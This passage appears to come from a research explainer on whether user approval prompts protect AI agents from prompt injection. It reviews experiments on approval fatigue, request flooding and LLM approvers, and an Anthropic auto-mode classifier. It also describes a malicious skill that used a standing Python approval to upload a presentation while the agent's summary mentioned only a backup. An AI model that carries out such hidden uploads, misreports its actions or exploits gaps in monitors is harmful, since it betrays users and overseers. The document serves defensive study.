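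For the fifteen language models, the explanation made almost no difference. They refused 30% of 23 attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card and none when they saw only the description. Most of those refusals occurred because the test's card showed placeholder text instead of a real message. Without them, the rate would have been about 2%.

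None of these approvers was a person. The researchers assumed the 20% chance of missing a changed name, so a success rate that depends on it isn't evidence of how often people miss such changes. Some products do use language models as approvers, but the models read every line each time, which people don't. The experiments do show that an approver may find no sign of an attack in the agent's description. When the fifteen models saw only the description, the attacks that relied on a hidden recipient or a false description got past all of them every time.

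An accurate display also fails if the software can run something other than what the user approved. Kodathala and colleagues examined tools for building agents, and in four of the eight cases they could measure, someone else could change the command between its approval and its execution. One of the four was Agno, where another researcher had already published the problem, but the attack still worked in the newest release they tested.

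### Too many requests

An agent under an attacker's influence can also keep asking until the user gives in. In five of the tools, the model could send the user 20 approval requests in a single step. When Kodathala and colleagues simulated repeated requests to the approver that overlooks some differences, the attack always succeeded. Limits on the number of requests, including a lockout after three refusals, reduced its success rate to between 45% and 60%.

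A further simulation looked at fatigue. In sessions of ten tasks, each request made the simulated user more likely to approve the next one.

- When the system asked about everything, 35% of attacks succeeded.
- When it asked about nothing, 62% did.
- When it asked only about amounts of money and new recipients, 31% did. Most of these (25 percentage points) were actions the system no longer asked about.

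Asking less often thus made the remaining requests much more effective at stopping attacks, but nearly all of that gain was lost because some attacks no longer triggered a request. The researchers chose how quickly the simulated user tired, and changing that rate changed which policy worked best. The simulation is a reason to think carefully about which actions need a request, but a company can't use it to determine how many requests its own users will tolerate.

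### How often people approve

The best figures on real users come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all requests. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything. But people often reject a plan because they want something done differently, which is a matter of taste more than safety.

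Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is more informative. The company hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text had been changed, so approving the request did no damage. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%).

This result is more worrying than anything in the simulations, because the request was accurate. The testers could see the dangerous command, and 86% approved it. An accurate display evidently isn't enough if people don't read or understand it. A shell command is much harder to understand than "send this file to these two people", so a better display might have helped. People blocked far more in Yan's study, where each request named the action, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this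 to the wording alone.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, because the company was about to replace it.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop could also arise because the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

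### One approval that covers later actions

Many products let users avoid repeated approval requests with a button such as "Yes, and don't ask again". In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) showed how an attacker can exploit this option.

A skill is a folder of instructions and programs that Claude uses for a certain kind of task. People can download skills written by strangers, so a malicious one is a form of human-assisted injection. The researchers took a real skill for editing PowerPoint presentations and added an instruction to run a backup program after each edit. The program actually uploaded the presentation to an outside server.

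They then asked Claude Code to change a slide. Claude needed Python, a programming language, to edit the file, so it asked for permission to run Python commands. The researchers chose the option not to be asked again, which was reasonable given what the request showed. But the backup program also ran on Python, so the same approval usually covered it, and the upload went ahead without another request. Claude's closing summary mentioned a backup but not the upload.

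The confirmation request the user saw in this attack came before the harmful action and was about something else. Reading the request more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the edit did need Python. To find the problem, the user would have had to read the skill's files before installing it. Schmotz and colleagues note that these can be long and can refer to further files.

The ordinary Claude website stopped the upload because it blocked most outgoing connections. The researchers changed the skill so that Claude instead gave the user a link whose address contained a password from the last slide. The attack then needed another action from the user, because the password would leak only if they clicked the link.

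Standing approvals are common. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission requests at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off. About half of command-line users have written their own rules for what to allow. Most of these rules permit any Python program or something equally broad, which is almost the same as permitting everything.

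A standing approval can be much narrower. Kodathala and colleagues designed one that covers only the same recipient, up to a fixed amount and for a limited time. In their simulation of an attacker trying to use an old approval for a new recipient, this design reduced the attacker's success rate from 20% to zero with the approver that overlooks some differences. With the approver that often approves without reading, the rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval now covered several actions.

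Claude Code's new default, auto mode, ignores rules broad enough to let any program run, so a Python approval like the one in the skill attack no longer lets a later upload through unchecked. Those broad rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### When a program answers instead of the user

In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so the user sees far fewer approval requests. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans in August 2026 and announced the same change for most Claude apps in October.

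The classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier had missed, so asking them as well would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It withholds the agent's own words, and the web pages and files the agent has read, to keep a misled agent from leading the classifier to a bad decision. This works well against a payload on a web page. If the page contains an instruction for Claude to send a password file somewhere, the classifier receives the user's request for a summary and an unrelated command to send the file.

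The classifier does receive the attacker's instructions when the user pastes them, and it could treat the action as authorized by the user. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but treated something in the conversation as consent when it didn't cover the action. The tests of auto mode against prompt injection used only payloads that arrived through tools, so they don't show how it handles pasted ones.

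Anthropic has since designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even with the user's consent. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This is a better safeguard than an approval request against a pasted payload that tries to steal files, because the attacker can't get around it by persuading the user to paste the right words.

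### A worked example

None of this work compares how often real attacks succeed with and without a confirmation step. The closest is Anthropic's review of Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But auto mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier, so the review doesn't show what happens with no check at all. It also covers the agent's mistakes in general, not just attacks. And users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

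Invented numbers can still show how the parts fit together. Suppose that 1,000 people see a lure and 100 of them supply the content. The model follows the payload in 4 of those 100 cases, the harmful capability is always within reach, and 75% of the users approve. The four-step formula gives

P(success) = 0.10 × 0.04 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.003

or three victims per 1,000 people. Without the request there would have been four, so it saves one person.

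A company could improve on this by making the display clearer or by blocking the action. In the table, the clearer display reduces the approval rate from 75% to 25%. The partial block stops 90% of the harmful transfers, and users still see the original approval request for the other 10%.

| Safeguard | Victims per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| No request | 4 |
| Request that 75% approve | 3 |
| Clearer request that 25% approve | 1 |
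| Partial block, then the original request | 0.3 |
| Complete block | 0 |

The clearer display would have to lower the approval rate to 7.5% to do as well as the partial block. That seems optimistic given the experiment with testers. Their approval rate of 86.4% would mean about 3.5 victims here, and the 95% rate late in a session would mean 3.8, which is hardly better than having no request.

Blocking an action also stops people who have a good reason to take it, whereas a clearer display takes them only a little more time. Blocking therefore suits actions that users seldom need, such as sending a conversation to an address that nobody has seen before. People often ask assistants to handle purchases and emails, so a company has little choice but to ask for approval, and the quality of the display matters more.

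Some designs block most attacks and leave the doubtful cases to the user. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a browser agent that looks at each part of a web page separately and asks the user before acting on content from third parties. In tests on 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past the agent's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for a conventional agent. The attacks that got past could at most produce a request for consent. Up to 9.6% of all the attacks would succeed if users approved 75% of those requests, and up to 3.2% if they approved 25%.

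### Why people who have pasted something may approve more often

The 75% in the example is the approval rate among people who have already fallen for the lure. It could be much higher than the rate among users in general, because the lure selects for people who don't check things.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 of the 1,000 people rarely read anything before clicking. Of these, 40% paste the text, and they approve 90% of requests. The other 800 are more careful. Only 2.5% of them paste the text, and they approve 15% of requests.

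| Group | People | Paste the text | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely read | 200 | 80 | 90% |
| More careful | 800 | 20 | 15% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 30% |

Across all 1,000 people, the approval rate is 30%. Among the 100 who paste, it is (80 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.15) / 100, or 75%. A company that tested its approval screen on a random sample of users would measure the 30% rate and predict 1.2 victims per 1,000 people, but the actual number would be 3.

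The lure can also change how people respond to approval requests. It can tell them in advance that the assistant will ask for permission and that they should agree, so the request looks like the next step in the instructions. Someone who has pasted a prompt to unlock a paid feature wants it to work and may see the request as the last obstacle.

A good lure weakens even an accurate display. A display like the trusted card works because the user can see that the action doesn't match what they asked for, but the lure gives them a reason for the mismatch. Kodathala and colleagues leave out the case of a person who knowingly approves a harmful action that the card describes truthfully.

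On the other hand, an unexpected request may remind people where the text came from and make them suspicious. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, and it probably depends on what the request shows. An attacker can easily write a lure that prepares people for a vague question about whether to continue, but would find it harder to explain why a prompt for better cover letters needs to send last month's email to an unfamiliar address.
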